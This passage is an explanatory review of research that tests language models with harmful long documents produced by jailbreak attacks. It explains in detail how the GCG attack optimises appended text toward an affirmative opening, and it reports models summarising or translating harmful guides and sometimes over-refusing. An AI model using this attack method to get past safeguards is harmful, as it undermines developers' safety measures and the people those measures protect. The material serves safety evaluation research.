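# Testing language model safety with harmful long documents produced by adversarial attacks

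## What is a safety-sensitive document, and why test a model with one?

Large language models are programs that produce text in reply to a written request, and the companies behind the best-known ones train them to turn some requests down. Most tests of that training put short harmful questions to a model. A smaller group of tests gives the model a long harmful text together with an ordinary job, such as summarising or translating it, and records whether the model does the job. Suitable harmful texts are not easy to come by. One way to get them is to attack a safety-trained model until it writes what it would normally refuse to write. Fu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, gave the products of such attacks the name safety-sensitive documents and tested several models with them. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computing that deals with human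 language.)

### Safety alignment, refusals and attacks

After training a chat model on a very large body of text, developers show it examples of requests and good replies so that it learns to follow instructions. Safety alignment is the training that makes a model decline harmful requests while staying useful. Much of it relies on human judgement. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had more than 70 crowd-workers rank competing answers to provocative questions, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They kept the rankings separate because an answer can be both helpful and very harmful, such as an accurate recipe for methamphetamine. Developers use such rankings in further training, which rewards the model for the kind of answer people preferred.

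Refusals are the most visible result. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes refusal training as a way to let models decline inappropriate or unsupported requests, so some refusals have nothing to do with danger. Refusals can also be hard to identify, because a model may say it cannot help and then help anyway. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore classify replies as full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance based on the help they actually provide. The 16 recent models they tested on the same 200 harmful requests complied 21% of the time, fully in 17% of cases and partly in 4%. Long documents probably give models more ways to comply partly, such as translating the first page of a text and then stopping.

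Some developers have also moved away from a sharp line between complying and refusing. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that the company trained its earlier models to either comply or refuse depending on the user's request, but trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer whose content stays within the safety rules. In principle this should matter for documents, because a translated weapons manual contains dangerous instructions even if the request for a translation is innocent. However, OpenAI's example is a question about igniting fireworks, with no document attached.

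An adversarial attack, or jailbreak, is an input built to make a safety-trained model produce what it would otherwise refuse. Some attackers write these inputs by hand, and others use a computer to search for them. Fu and colleagues used an automatic method from 2023, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), and started from AdvBench, a list of 520 short harmful requests. Researchers mostly attack a model to find out how easily its safety training fails. Here the attack supplies the material for a later test.

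### Short questions and long documents

Public test sets mostly use short questions. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 open datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models, all from before the end of 2024. Of these, 88 consist of chat-style prompts (open questions and instructions) and another 24 of multiple-choice questions. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety*, found that existing safety benchmarks (standard sets of test items with a fixed way of scoring) typically involve short queries with no accompanying text. The prompts that Ji and colleagues used, for example, average fewer than 14 words.

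Testers have decent reasons to use short, chat-style prompts. People mostly use these models by chatting with them, so such prompts resemble real use. A short harmful question is also easy to write, and its harm is obvious, so a tester knows how the model should respond and can score the reply as a pass or a fail. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% evaluate only predefined risks and 79% reduce safety to a pass or fail rate. They note that the usual fixed prompts make measurement easier. Researchers also use the format out of habit. Of the 59 datasets from 2024 in the review by Röttger and colleagues, 34 took some or all of their entries from older datasets, which tends to keep the format in use.

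The safety datasets that Fu and colleagues surveyed, for both training and testing, all consisted of chat or questions and answers. A model trained on such data could learn to refuse harmful questions but learn very little about harmful documents. A test made of questions would not reveal this gap, because it would only cover the kinds of cases the model was trained on.

Summarising, translating and classifying also differ from answering a question, such as how to pick a lock, because the user must supply a source text as well as an instruction. Researchers call this conditional text generation, meaning that what the model should write depends on both. Fu and colleagues took their instructions from FLAN, a 2022 collection of templates for routine language tasks. The tasks included summarising a text, translating it from English into Chinese, judging whether its sentiment is positive or negative,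 assigning it to a topic such as business or sport, and restoring its capital letters.

These instructions are harmless on their own, so any danger in the request comes from the document. A tester can't find out how a model handles such requests by rewording the short questions, and needs to pair harmless instructions with harmful documents.

The tasks differ in how much of the document their output contains. A translation reproduces nearly all of it in another language, a summary keeps the main points, and a topic label keeps almost nothing. Testers therefore have a reason to run several tasks on the same document, since it would be odd for a model to treat a one-word label and a full translation as equally risky.

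### Task-level and content-level safety

Suppose a user asks a model to translate a text into French. The text could be a newspaper article about a town library, or a manual for breaking into houses, with practical advice on locks and alarms. The instruction is the same in both cases.

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) distinguish task-level safety from content-level safety. Task-level safety means refusing a harmful instruction, while content-level safety means noticing harmful material that arrives with a harmless instruction. They classify an instruction by ignoring any text the user supplies and asking whether the instruction alone would break the provider's usage policy. A request to write the break-in manual would fail this check, but the request for a French translation passes, even when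 the text is the manual.

A model with only task-level safety would refuse to write the manual but would translate it as readily as the library article. To show content-level safety, a model would have to refuse to translate the manual and still translate the article. A model that refused both would show a reluctance to translate, but no ability to tell the texts apart. The article is a benign control document, a harmless text that the tester gives to the model with the same instruction so that a general reluctance to translate isn't mistaken for content-level safety.

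Chu and colleagues compare the model to human professionals. They cite the code of ethics of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters, which, on their account, requires members to refuse material that could harm the public interest, even though translating is morally neutral in itself. They conclude that a well-aligned model should stop too. That conclusion goes beyond the code and is contestable, because a police officer who has seized the manual may need the translation, and the text already exists whether or not the model translates it. The distinction between the two levels is useful even to someone who thinks refusal is often the wrong response, because it separates whether a model notices harmful material from what it should then do.

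### The definition, and other sources of harmful text

Fu and colleagues define safety-sensitive documents as texts obtained by jailbreaking a safety-aligned model, which means using an adversarial attack to produce text the model would refuse to write if asked plainly. A text qualifies because of how it was produced, so no reader has to judge it harmful. The refusal substitutes for that judgement because, if a model with strong safety training declines to write something, the people who trained it presumably wanted it to avoid such material.

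Testing a model with documents it initially refused to write helps narrow down why it later fails. Suppose a model refuses to write a guide to tax fraud, writes one under attack, and later summarises the same guide when a user simply asks it to. A gap in its training about tax fraud is an unlikely explanation for the summary, since the training was enough to produce the first refusal. The change of task from writing to summarising is a more likely one.

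The inference is not conclusive, because the model refused a one-line request and later summarised a long passage, so the length and wording changed along with the task. The inference is also strongest when the same model wrote the document and takes the test. For any other model, the tester is assuming that it too would have refused to write the text.

Other researchers get their harmful texts without attacking anything.

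The first alternative is a model without safety training. Ji and colleagues collected answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model that Fu and colleagues class as not safety-aligned, and paid people to label each question and answer as safe or unsafe. Such models answer nearly every question, malicious or not, so the human labels are the only evidence of whether a text from one of them is safe.

An "uncensored" model is trained to comply fully with whatever the user asks. Chu and colleagues had one write harmful questions and answer them, then kept the answers that an automatic moderation service flagged as harmful.

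The third source is the web. Lu and colleagues had crowd-workers search for pages on dangerous or sensitive subjects. The resulting texts average 5,424 words and do not reflect any model's writing habits. However, a page about a dangerous subject is not necessarily harmful, and the workers also wrote instructions meant to draw out an unsafe reply. Their test therefore combines risky instructions with risky material, while the other tests try to keep the instructions harmless.

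### The four steps of a test

Tests with harmful documents follow the same basic steps, wherever the documents come from. The tester first obtains the documents. If a model wrote them, it is called the source model. Fu and colleagues used two source models, Llama2-7B and Vicuna-7B, both small open models from 2023. Documents collected from the web have no source model.

The second step is to pair each document with one or more tasks. This mostly means putting a fixed instruction and the document into a single input. Using the same documents for every task allows a fair comparison between tasks.

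In the third step, the tester sends these inputs to the model under test, called the target model, and collects its responses. Chu and colleagues combined 1,357 harmful texts with nine tasks and collected 12,213 responses from each of nine target models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro. The same model can be both the one attacked to produce the documents and the target, as Llama2-7B was for Fu and colleagues. In the basic form of the test, this step involves no attack. The target model receives a document and an everyday instruction, as it might from any user, so the results show how it handles harmful material but do not directly measure how well it withstands jailbreaks.

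In the last step, a judge, which may be a classifier, another language model or a person, scores each response. Some studies measure the task process rate, which is how often the target model performs the task instead of refusing. Others measure the harmful response rate, which is how often its output is itself harmful. The two rates can differ widely on the same responses. If the target model reads the break-in manual and replies with the single word "negative", the response counts only toward the task process rate, because it contains nothing that would help a burglar. If the model translates the manual into French, the response counts toward both rates.

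## How do adversarial attacks produce the documents?

Fu and colleagues started with 520 short requests. They attacked two models, collected what the models wrote, and ran the results through two automatic filters, which left 6,985 documents. Their choices in this process affect the length and variety of the documents, and therefore what a test that uses them can measure.

### The seed requests

The requests come from AdvBench, a benchmark that Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* to measure their attack, GCG. AdvBench has two lists. One contains 500 harmful strings, short passages that an attacker tries to make a model reproduce word for word. The other contains harmful behaviours, which are instructions such as a request for a tutorial on identity theft. An attack on a behaviour succeeds if the model makes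 any reasonable attempt to comply. Fu and colleagues used the behaviours, which are better suited to producing long answers.

Zou and colleagues wrote 50 of the behaviours, a small part of the list, and had an uncensored model produce the rest by imitating random samples of those 50. Some entries nearly repeat each other, as one might expect from a list made this way.

Sources disagree on how many behaviours AdvBench lists. Zou and colleagues give 500, and so did Fu and colleagues in the first version of their paper, from December 2023. Their June 2024 revision gives 520, and later results support that figure. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested several commercial models on AdvBench without any attack and found that GPT-5.2 gave an unsafe answer 0.19% of the time. That rate matches one unsafe answer in 520 requests, since one in 500 would be 0.20%.

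Those results also suggest that the requests on the 2023 list still call for safety-sensitive documents. A text qualifies only if a safety-trained model would refuse to write it, so the list could have gone out of date as developers revised their rules. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI gave unsafe answers to between 0.19% and 2.5% of the requests. A low rate of unsafe answers doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of refusals, since a model can also answer a dubious request harmlessly, but current models clearly still treat these requests with caution.

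### What the attack optimises

Before GCG, people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand, which takes ingenuity and would be a slow way to fill a dataset with thousands of texts. Earlier automatic methods did badly against models with strong safety training. When Zou and colleagues tried three of them on individual requests to Llama2-7B, two never worked and the third worked 45% of the time.

GCG leaves the harmful request as it is and adds text after it. To choose the added text, the attacker needs a number that gets smaller as the attack gets closer to working. Zou and colleagues base this number on the probability that the model begins its reply by agreeing to the request and restating it in a particular phrase. If the request is for a guide to tax fraud, the phrase could be "Sure, here is a guide to tax fraud".

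A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far. The probability of a whole phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated with the earlier ones already in place. The loss, which is the quantity the attacker tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of that product:

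loss = −log p(affirmative opening | request + added text)

Suppose the opening phrase has five tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.01, the phrase's probability is one in ten billion and the loss is about 23, using natural logarithms. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the phrase's probability is 0.59 and the loss is about 0.5. The loss would be zero if the model were certain to begin its reply with the phrase.

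At each step, the search uses the model's gradients to estimate how replacing each token in the added text would change the loss, and shortlists replacements based on these estimates. It then calculates the actual loss for a sample from the shortlist and keeps the best replacement.

Calculating gradients requires the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Companies that offer a model only through a website don't release its weights. This is a practical reason to use open models such as Llama2-7B and Vicuna-7B as source models, whichever model one wants to test afterwards.

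### Why nobody plans the rest of the document

The loss covers only the opening phrase. Zou and colleagues considered making the model produce one specific harmful text in full, but decided against it for two reasons. A request for instructions has many acceptable answers, and the model may be more likely to give one that the attacker didn't pick. A fixed text would also tie the attack to a single request, and they wanted added text that would work for many.

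Fixing the opening is often enough because a model bases each new token on the ones it has already written. If a reply has begun by agreeing and naming what comes next, the requested text is a more natural continuation than a refusal. Zou and colleagues describe the model as entering a kind of "mode" in which it produces the objectionable content. Their success rates are consistent with this explanation, but it is more an intuition than a theory. Restating the request also matters, because an opening that only agreed could lead to a reply on another subject instead of the harmful document.

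The attack fixes perhaps a dozen tokens and the model supplies the remaining thousand or more, which is convenient for someone building a test set. In the tax-fraud case, the attack doesn't specify which taxes to cover, how many steps to describe or when to stop. The model fills in these details from its training, and the result tends to look like a chatbot's answer. *Cross-Task Defense* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study that trained models to refuse such documents, prints part of a trespassing guide from its test set. The guide has numbered headings with lettered steps underneath, much like a chatbot's reply to an ordinary question.

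Nobody has checked the content of the documents. A model can agree to write a harmful guide and then write something vague or wrong. Zou and colleagues scored their attacks by whether the model made a reasonable attempt at the task, and they acknowledge that models differ in how well they can give correct instructions. A successful attack therefore shows that the model stopped refusing, but not that its guide would work. This may not matter much when testing whether target models notice harmful material, because a bad guide to tax fraud is still recognisable as one. It matters more when estimating how much damage a translation of the guide could do.

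The text that the attacker added does not become part of the document. Fu and colleagues point out in *Cross-Task Defense* that this makes the documents harder to screen out than the attacks behind them. A filter that measures how improbable text is can detect GCG's added text, which is often close to gibberish, but would not readily detect a fluent guide to trespassing. A target model that processes the guide therefore receives only ordinary prose.

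### From 520 requests to 6,985 documents

Each search tries many versions of the added text before it finishes, and some of the intermediate versions already get the model to answer. Fu and colleagues fed these versions back to the two source models and collected a document from each answer. This produced 8,386 raw texts, or about 16 per request, compared with the 1,040 they would have had by taking one document per request from each model.

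In the first version of their paper, Fu and colleagues report taking the intermediate texts from individual attacks, which tailor the added text to one request. The revision instead describes universal attacks, which look for added text that works on many requests. Both versions give the same number of texts before and after each filter, so they seem to have corrected the description rather than built a new dataset.

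Neither version gives the number of texts from each source model, which matters because the two models differ. GCG succeeded more often against Vicuna-7B than against Llama2-7B in every comparison that Zou and colleagues ran, so Vicuna may have supplied more of the texts. Fu and colleagues define the documents as coming from source models with strong safety training. They left Vicuna out as a target model because they found that it carries out routine tasks on harmful documents almost 100% of the time. Vicuna could still fit the definition, since a model can refuse blunt requests and still summarise anything. But it might have answered some of the requests without any attack, and those texts would not meet the definition.

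The first filter was a language detector. It removed 813 texts that it did not classify as English and left 7,573.

The second filter removed repetitive texts, since small models writing long outputs can repeat the same sentence until they reach the length limit. For each text, Fu and colleagues divided the number of novel tokens by the total number of tokens, and they discarded the text if the result was below 0.25. If "novel" means distinct, a text of 400 tokens with only 80 distinct ones scores 0.20 and is discarded. This filter removed another 588 texts and left the final 6,985.

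A fixed threshold for the share of distinct tokens is harder for longer texts to meet, because writers introduce new words more slowly as a text goes on. To score 0.25, a text of 400 tokens needs 100 distinct tokens, and a text of 1,600 tokens needs 400. But words like "the" and "of" appear early and then recur, and a guide to tax fraud repeats words like "income" and "receipts".

Suppose the model continues the 400-token text, which has 120 distinct tokens, for another 400 tokens in the same style. The second half might also use 120 distinct tokens, of which only 50 are new. Each half scores 0.30 by itself, so the filter would keep either one. The whole text has 170 distinct tokens out of 800 and scores 0.21, so the filter drops it.

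Fu and colleagues do not report the lengths of the 588 discarded texts, so it is hard to know how many were discarded only because they were long. A bias against long texts is awkward in a dataset meant for testing long documents. Fu and colleagues could have avoided it by measuring repetition over stretches of equal length, such as 400 tokens, and discarding a text only if one stretch was too repetitive.

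Neither filter tests for harm. Texts were included based on the request that produced them, so any English text with enough variety in its wording stayed in the dataset regardless of its content.

### How long the documents are

Fu and colleagues give the average length of the final documents as 1,520 in their paper, without a unit, and as 1,520 tokens on their project page. They do not name the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, and different tokenisers give different counts. At the usual rate for English of about three-quarters of a word per token, the average document has around 1,100 words, which is roughly 80 times as long as a typical BeaverTails prompt but about a fifth as long as the web documents that Lu and colleagues collected for LongSafety.

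For the follow-up study, *Cross-Task Defense*, Fu and colleagues combined attack-made documents with harmful answers from BeaverTails into a training set of 2,000 documents. These average about 703 tokens, which looks low compared with the earlier figure. The BeaverTails answers are probably much shorter, which would pull the average down. Without the proportions of the mix, we can't tell whether the two figures are consistent.

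### The smaller sets

The 6,985 documents average about 13 per request, but answers to the same request are not independent tests. If a target model refuses to translate all 13 documents about tax fraud, the tester learns little more than from a single refusal. A request that yielded 40 documents would also count far more in the results than one that yielded two. Fu and colleagues drew a smaller, more varied set to reduce this problem, and two more sets to compare documents of different harmfulness.

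| Set | Documents | How Fu and colleagues chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 6,985 | Every text that passed both filters |
| Diverse-Topic | 1,000 | One text from each of 1,000 clusters of similar texts |
| Most-Harmful | 1,000 | The highest scores for toxicity |
| Least-Harmful | 1,000 | The lowest scores for toxicity |

A small language model turned each document into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. K-means, a standard algorithm, then used these numbers to sort the documents into 1,000 clusters, and one document from each cluster went into the Diverse-Topic set. This reduces the repetition but cannot remove it. With 1,000 documents and only 520 requests, at least 480 documents must answer a request that another document in the set already answers. Picking one document per request would have given a smaller set without that overlap.

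It is also unclear how much of each document the clustering used. A forum post by luciancap001, *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, quotes the documentation of the small model that Fu and colleagues used. By default, the model ignores everything after the first 256 word pieces, which are roughly tokens. The post also mentions a software change that raised one of the limits to 512. With either limit, the model would ignore about two-thirds or more of an average document.

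Fu and colleagues do not say whether they changed the default. If they kept it, the clusters reflect how the documents begin. This may matter little for a set meant to cover many topics, because GCG pushes the source model to name the topic in the opening words. But documents that begin alike could still give quite different advice, and the clusters would not reflect that difference.

For an experiment on document length, the researchers switched to BeaverTails because, they said, their own attack-made documents were not diverse enough.

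The method behind the other two sets does not fully justify their names. Fu and colleagues ranked all the documents with a program called Detoxify to separate those such as bomb-making instructions from milder ones, such as a fake customer review. Unitary, the company that makes Detoxify, trained it to recognise toxic comments and describes it in *Detoxify endpoints* as a tool for detecting hateful or offensive language. The categories listed in Unitary's *toxic bert* include threats, insults, obscenity and attacks on people's identity, but not dangerous instructions.

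"Most toxic" and "least toxic" would be more accurate names for the sets, because a calm, polite guide to poisoning someone could score lower than a rude restaurant review. Target models refused documents in the Most-Harmful set more often, but offensive wording may have contributed to those refusals as much as danger did.

### Attacks and test sets since 2023

GCG had high success rates when it was new. Zou and colleagues succeeded on 99% of individual requests to Vicuna-7B and 56% of those to Llama2-7B. A single piece of added text, tuned on a small group of requests, worked on 98% of unseen requests to Vicuna and 84% of those to Llama2. Added text produced using open models also worked on some commercial ones. They reached 87% on GPT-3.5 and 47% on GPT-4, but only 2% on Claude 2, counting a request as a success if any of several versions worked. They informed the companies before publishing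 and expected their printed examples to stop working.

Those models are all old now, but gradient-based attacks still compare well with other jailbreaks on newer ones. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li and colleagues compared 56 jailbreak techniques on eight recent open models and found GCG among the three most effective categories. A high ranking does not mean that the attack usually succeeds, and the comparison did not include commercial models. The study also found that several developers' newer models were safer overall than their predecessors.

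Testers can make the documents without attacking the newest models. They need only one source model that refuses harmful requests when asked plainly but complies under attack. Llama2-7B still fits that description because the copies people downloaded in 2023 have not changed.

Even so, newer test sets get their documents in other ways. Lu and colleagues collected theirs from the web in 2025, and Chu and colleagues had an uncensored model write theirs in 2026. *Cross-Task Defense* reuses documents from Fu and colleagues' earlier attacks, including 100 from the Diverse-Topic set for testing.

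Convenience is a likely reason to use an uncensored model instead of an attack. An attack requires a long search and yields texts of uneven quality, while an uncensored model will write the same kind of text on request. Such models were already available in 2023, when Zou and colleagues used one to write most of AdvBench, so Fu and colleagues could have used one too. But then they would not have had the initial refusal, which is their evidence that a text is harmful.

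## How did models treat the documents when given different tasks?

Fu and colleagues gave Llama2 the same harmful documents with different instructions and found that its refusals depended heavily on the instruction. On the Diverse-Topic set, Llama2-7B summarised 31.6% of the documents but translated only 10.1%. The researchers ran the same tests on the larger Llama2-13B and a much smaller test on Google's Gemini-pro. They first reported the work in December 2023 and published the final version at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in August 2024. Developers have since replaced the models tested.

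### The eight conditions

Five of the eight conditions used the routine tasks described earlier: summarising, translating into Chinese, judging sentiment, choosing a topic and restoring capital letters. In the topic task, the model could choose business, science and technology, world news, sport or none of these, so even a guide to tax fraud could be labelled accurately.

For question answering, a separate language model wrote a question about each document, and the target model had to answer it from the text. Refusals in this task are harder to interpret because the question itself could be harmful. For example, a question generated from a break-in manual could easily be about how to get past the alarm, and the target model might refuse to answer that even without the manual.

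Next sentence prediction is also not a clearly harmless instruction, because the model had to write the next sentence of a harmful document as well as read it.

In the eighth condition, the model received the document with no instruction. This shows how it reacts to the text alone and gives a baseline for the other seven conditions.

Fu and colleagues counted a document as processed if the response contained none of a fixed list of refusal phrases. This method is rough because it does not distinguish a good summary from an irrelevant reply. They also left out three open models that almost never refused: Vicuna-7B, ChatGLM2-6B and Falcon-7B. The experiment therefore shows how refusals vary between tasks in models that do refuse some documents, but it is weak evidence of how often models in general refuse.

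### Results for Llama2

The table shows Llama2-7B's task process rates, as percentages, when the conversation had no earlier exchanges. The BeaverTails texts are the 1,000 longest harmful answers from one version of Ji and colleagues' dataset. The other four sets contain the documents produced by the attacks.

| Task | Most-Harmful | Full | Diverse-Topic | Least-Harmful | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
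| Summarising | 17.4 | 26.0 | 31.6 | 39.0 | 34.4 |
| Restoring capitals | 7.1 | 16.1 | 24.3 | 30.6 | 30.1 |
| Judging sentiment | 10.5 | 18.9 | 19.2 | 31.4 | 34.9 |
| Document alone | 7.2 | 11.6 | 17.2 | 24.1 | 32.1 |
| Choosing a topic | 7.1 | 12.7 | 17.0 | 25.4 | 22.7 |
| Next sentence | 5.1 | 8.7 | 11.3 | 21.2 | 19.2 |
| Question answering | 9.4 | 12.8 | 10.2 | 23.6 | 30.4 |
| Translating | 2.3 | 7.7 | 10.1 | 19.0 | 7.7 |

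Translating had the lowest rate in all five sets, and summarising had the highest in all but BeaverTails, where Llama2-7B judged the sentiment of 34.9% of the texts and summarised 34.4%. That difference of five texts in 1,000 is too small to mean much, but it counts against Fu and colleagues' statement that summarising was consistently the weakest task.

Chance does not plausibly explain the main gap, between summarising and translating, which is more than 21 percentage points on the Diverse-Topic set. With 1,000 documents, the margin of error is about three points for a rate near 30% and two points for a rate near 10%. The real margins are somewhat wider because many of the documents answer the same request. The order of the tasks in between is much less certain. For example, question answering is level with translating on the Diverse-Topic set but has the third-highest rate on the Most-Harmful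 set.

Llama2-13B showed a similar pattern. Summarising had the highest rate in all five sets, and translating had the lowest in all but the Least-Harmful set. Llama2-13B was no more cautious than the smaller Llama2-7B, and had a higher rate in 33 of the 40 combinations of task and set. It summarised 40.9% of the Diverse-Topic documents.

The wording of the instructions does not seem to explain the differences between tasks either. Fu and colleagues averaged Llama2-7B's results over five FLAN templates for each task, using all the documents, and the differences remained.

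Llama2-7B refused to summarise about two-thirds of the Diverse-Topic set and more than four-fifths of the Most-Harmful set. Its safety training clearly affected summaries, though less than it affected translations. The abstract by Fu and colleagues can make this difference seem larger than it was, because it says that models can effectively summarise malicious long documents but often refuse to translate them.

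Giving the model a document alone helps separate the effect of the text from the effect of the instruction. When Llama2-7B received a Diverse-Topic document with no instruction, it responded without refusing 17.2% of the time. Asking for a summary nearly doubled that rate, while asking for a translation reduced it to 10.1%. On BeaverTails, asking for a translation reduced the rate even more, from 32.1% to 7.7%.

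The gap between the two rates means that, of the 1,000 Diverse-Topic documents, the model must have summarised at least 215 that it refused to translate. It was therefore not simply refusing every text it judged harmful.

Every task had a much higher rate on the Least-Harmful set than on the Most-Harmful set, so the content of the documents, or at least their wording, also mattered.

All five sets consist of harmful texts, so the comparison has no benign control documents. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether Llama2-7B tended to avoid translating harmful documents in particular, or long English texts into Chinese in general.

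### Refusals and the harm in the output

Fu and colleagues expected that models would tend to refuse the tasks whose output could do the most damage, as a cautious model reasonably might. To check, they scored the outputs with a classifier from the BeaverTails project, which estimates how likely a text is to fall into each of several categories of harm. They took the highest estimate as the score. Summaries, translations and texts with restored capitals scored highest because they keep most of the source, and sentiment judgements scored much lower.

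These scores did not predict which tasks Llama2-7B refused. It refused translation most often, as expected, but summarising and restoring capitals had the two highest process rates on the Diverse-Topic set.

Restoring capitals and translating both return the whole document, so either way the user ends up with a complete guide to tax fraud. Yet Llama2-7B restored the capitals in 24.3% of the Diverse-Topic documents and translated 10.1%. One could defend this difference by saying that a translation does more harm, because it makes the guide available to people who can't read the original, while restoring capitals returns English text the user already has.

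That defence does not apply to the sentiment task. Llama2-7B refused to judge the sentiment of 80.8% of the same documents but refused to summarise only 68.4%, even though a summary might help someone planning tax fraud and a one-word label would not. Under a policy based on the harm in the output, the model would refuse to summarise more often than it refused to judge sentiment.

### Earlier responses and the Gemini result

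Fu and colleagues also found that complying with one task made Llama2-7B more likely to comply with a later one. Its translation rate on the Most-Harmful set rose from 2.3% to 21.0%. Testers therefore need to start a new conversation for each document, or its result will partly reflect earlier responses.

Gemini-pro showed an even wider gap than Llama2, but only when all the documents shared one continuous chat. In that test, Fu and colleagues gave the model 100 documents, of which it summarised 28 and translated 4. When they started a new chat for each document, it summarised 42 and translated 39, a difference that could easily be chance.

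Fu and colleagues used the continuous chat so that the trend would build up, and they conclude that the Gemini results confirm significant disparities between tasks. The separate chats are a fairer test of that claim because they resemble a user bringing a single document and are closer to the single-document tests of Llama2. In a continuous chat, one early refusal could lead to many others, so the 96 refusals to translate are not independent decisions.

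For GPT-4, Fu and colleagues describe a similar trend on only a small number of documents and illustrate it with examples. The strong evidence for a gap between summarising and translating therefore comes from one family of models.

### Does mismatched training explain the differences?

Fu and colleagues suggest that safety training dealt mostly with harmful questions, while the training that makes a model useful covered many kinds of instructions, including summarising and translating. The model might therefore treat a request to summarise a guide to tax fraud as an ordinary task. The researchers present this as speculation and say they had no direct way to measure it.

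*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of training its Llama models, broadly fits this idea. Annotators wrote harmful prompts in a range of question styles. The styles the paper names include role play, false premises, misspellings and languages other than English, but not a routine task applied to a document.

The prompts were also short. Meta trained its safety scoring model partly on a public Anthropic dataset about harmless answers, whose prompts average 15.7 tokens. Prompts in Meta's own data, which covers both safety and helpfulness, average 31.4 tokens. The public data it used for helpfulness includes a summarisation dataset whose prompts average 336 tokens. Llama2's training therefore probably included many long texts to summarise well and few to refuse.

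When Meta tested the effect of adding safety data, it also used far fewer safety samples (at most about 0.1 million) than helpfulness samples (about 0.9 million). This imbalance alone does not support the explanation, since a small amount of safety data could still cover many tasks.

Chu and colleagues looked for the missing cases in hh-rlhf, the Anthropic collection that contains the harmlessness data Meta used. They read 500 samples and found no safety examples resembling translation. This is useful evidence, but not proof, that the collection has none. It contains about 166,000 comparisons, and even if the 500 were a random sample, the whole collection could plausibly contain up to about 1,000 such examples.

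Independent evidence also suggests that safety training carries over poorly from one kind of task to another. *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) used the same 1,442 harmful requests in several formats. In one, the model received only the request. In another, it judged whether a given reply was safe, and in a third it chose between a harmful reply and a harmless one.

Llama2-7B gave harmful answers to only 0.28% of the plain requests. But it got 26.66% of the safety judgements wrong and made the wrong choice 56.24% of the time, worse than choosing at random. Most of the 13 models that Mou and colleagues tested also did worse on the judging tasks than on the plain requests. They suggest that developers designed safety training for tasks where the model writes a reply, without considering tasks where it judges one.

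A wrong judgement is different from processing a harmful document, though, and some of the errors were over-refusals. Llama2-13B got 31.62% of the choices wrong, almost half of them because it refused to choose. Poor carry-over between tasks can make a model too cautious as well as too compliant. The distinction between writing and judging also cannot explain why Llama2 treated summaries and translations differently, because both involve writing.

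Another experiment by Chu and colleagues suggests that models may be able to notice harmful content but often don't check for it. They asked six models to translate 94 hateful texts. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced harmful output for all of them when given the ordinary instruction, and for 27.7% when told to check the text for safety first. With the same check, the other five models, including Llama2, produced harmful output less than 5% of the time.

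Chu and colleagues conclude that the models can already distinguish harmful from harmless content. The experiment does not quite establish this, because all 94 texts were harmful, and a model that treated every text as harmful would have scored just as well. But the result fits the view that models are capable of caution that an ordinary translation request does not trigger.

The explanation accounts much less well for the differences between document tasks. Fu and colleagues say that the data used to make models useful commonly includes translation. If its safety training neglected translation, Llama2-7B should have translated readily, but it did so less often than it did any other task. They also say that restoring capitals is probably rare in the same data. This should have made the model less likely to do it, but restoring capitals had the second-highest rate on the Diverse-Topic set.

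Llama2-7B answered questions about a larger share of documents than it translated in all five sets, although the difference on the Diverse-Topic set was a single document. One would have expected question answering to have the lowest rate, since it is the condition closest to ordinary safety training.

Translation may be a special case because it involved Chinese. Llama2's pretraining text was about 90% English and only 0.13% Chinese, and Meta warned in *Llama 2* that the model might not be suitable for use in languages other than English. A model with weak Chinese might also decline to translate a harmless article. Safety training could also have made Llama2 more likely to refuse requests involving other languages, since annotators wrote some of the harmful prompts in them.

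A researcher could easily test these possibilities by asking Llama2 to translate harmless English documents into Chinese and harmful Chinese documents into English. If it often refused the harmless documents, or readily translated the harmful ones, the language would explain the translation results better than safety training would. Gemini-pro's near-equal rates in separate chats offer some support for this explanation, as does the later finding by Chu and colleagues that translation was the task most likely to produce harmful output.

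Fu and colleagues support their explanation with two further findings. Models processed longer harmful texts more often on most tasks, which fits the idea that safety training used short prompts. Models were also more likely to comply if they had complied earlier in the conversation, which Fu and colleagues argue shows that usefulness takes priority over safety once a model has started to help. But a general tendency to continue in the same way within a conversation would have the same effect, whatever the model's training had covered.

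A stronger test would be to train several copies of one model on the same usefulness data and vary only which tasks the safety data covers. If a copy trained to refuse harmful documents in summarisation tasks still summarised as many new ones as the other copies did, the explanation would be wrong. In *Cross-Task Defense*, Fu and colleagues did something similar and found that refusal examples for one task also made models process fewer harmful documents in other tasks, with summarisation examples carrying over best. This shows training can change the behaviour, but training on refusals would probably lower the processing rates whatever had made them high.

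To explain the order of the tasks, researchers would also need to compare the process rates with how often each task appears in Llama2's usefulness data and in its safety data. Meta has described its own preference data but has not released it, so outsiders can't make that comparison for the model that provides most of the evidence.

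## Do documents from other sources give the same result?

Tests with documents from other sources support the main concern of Fu and colleagues, that models with safety training often carry out ordinary tasks on harmful text. The ranking of tasks differs, however. In Fu and colleagues' tests, Llama2 refused translation more often than any other task, but in a larger test that Chu and colleagues published in March 2026, translation led to harmful output most often.

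### Texts from an uncensored model

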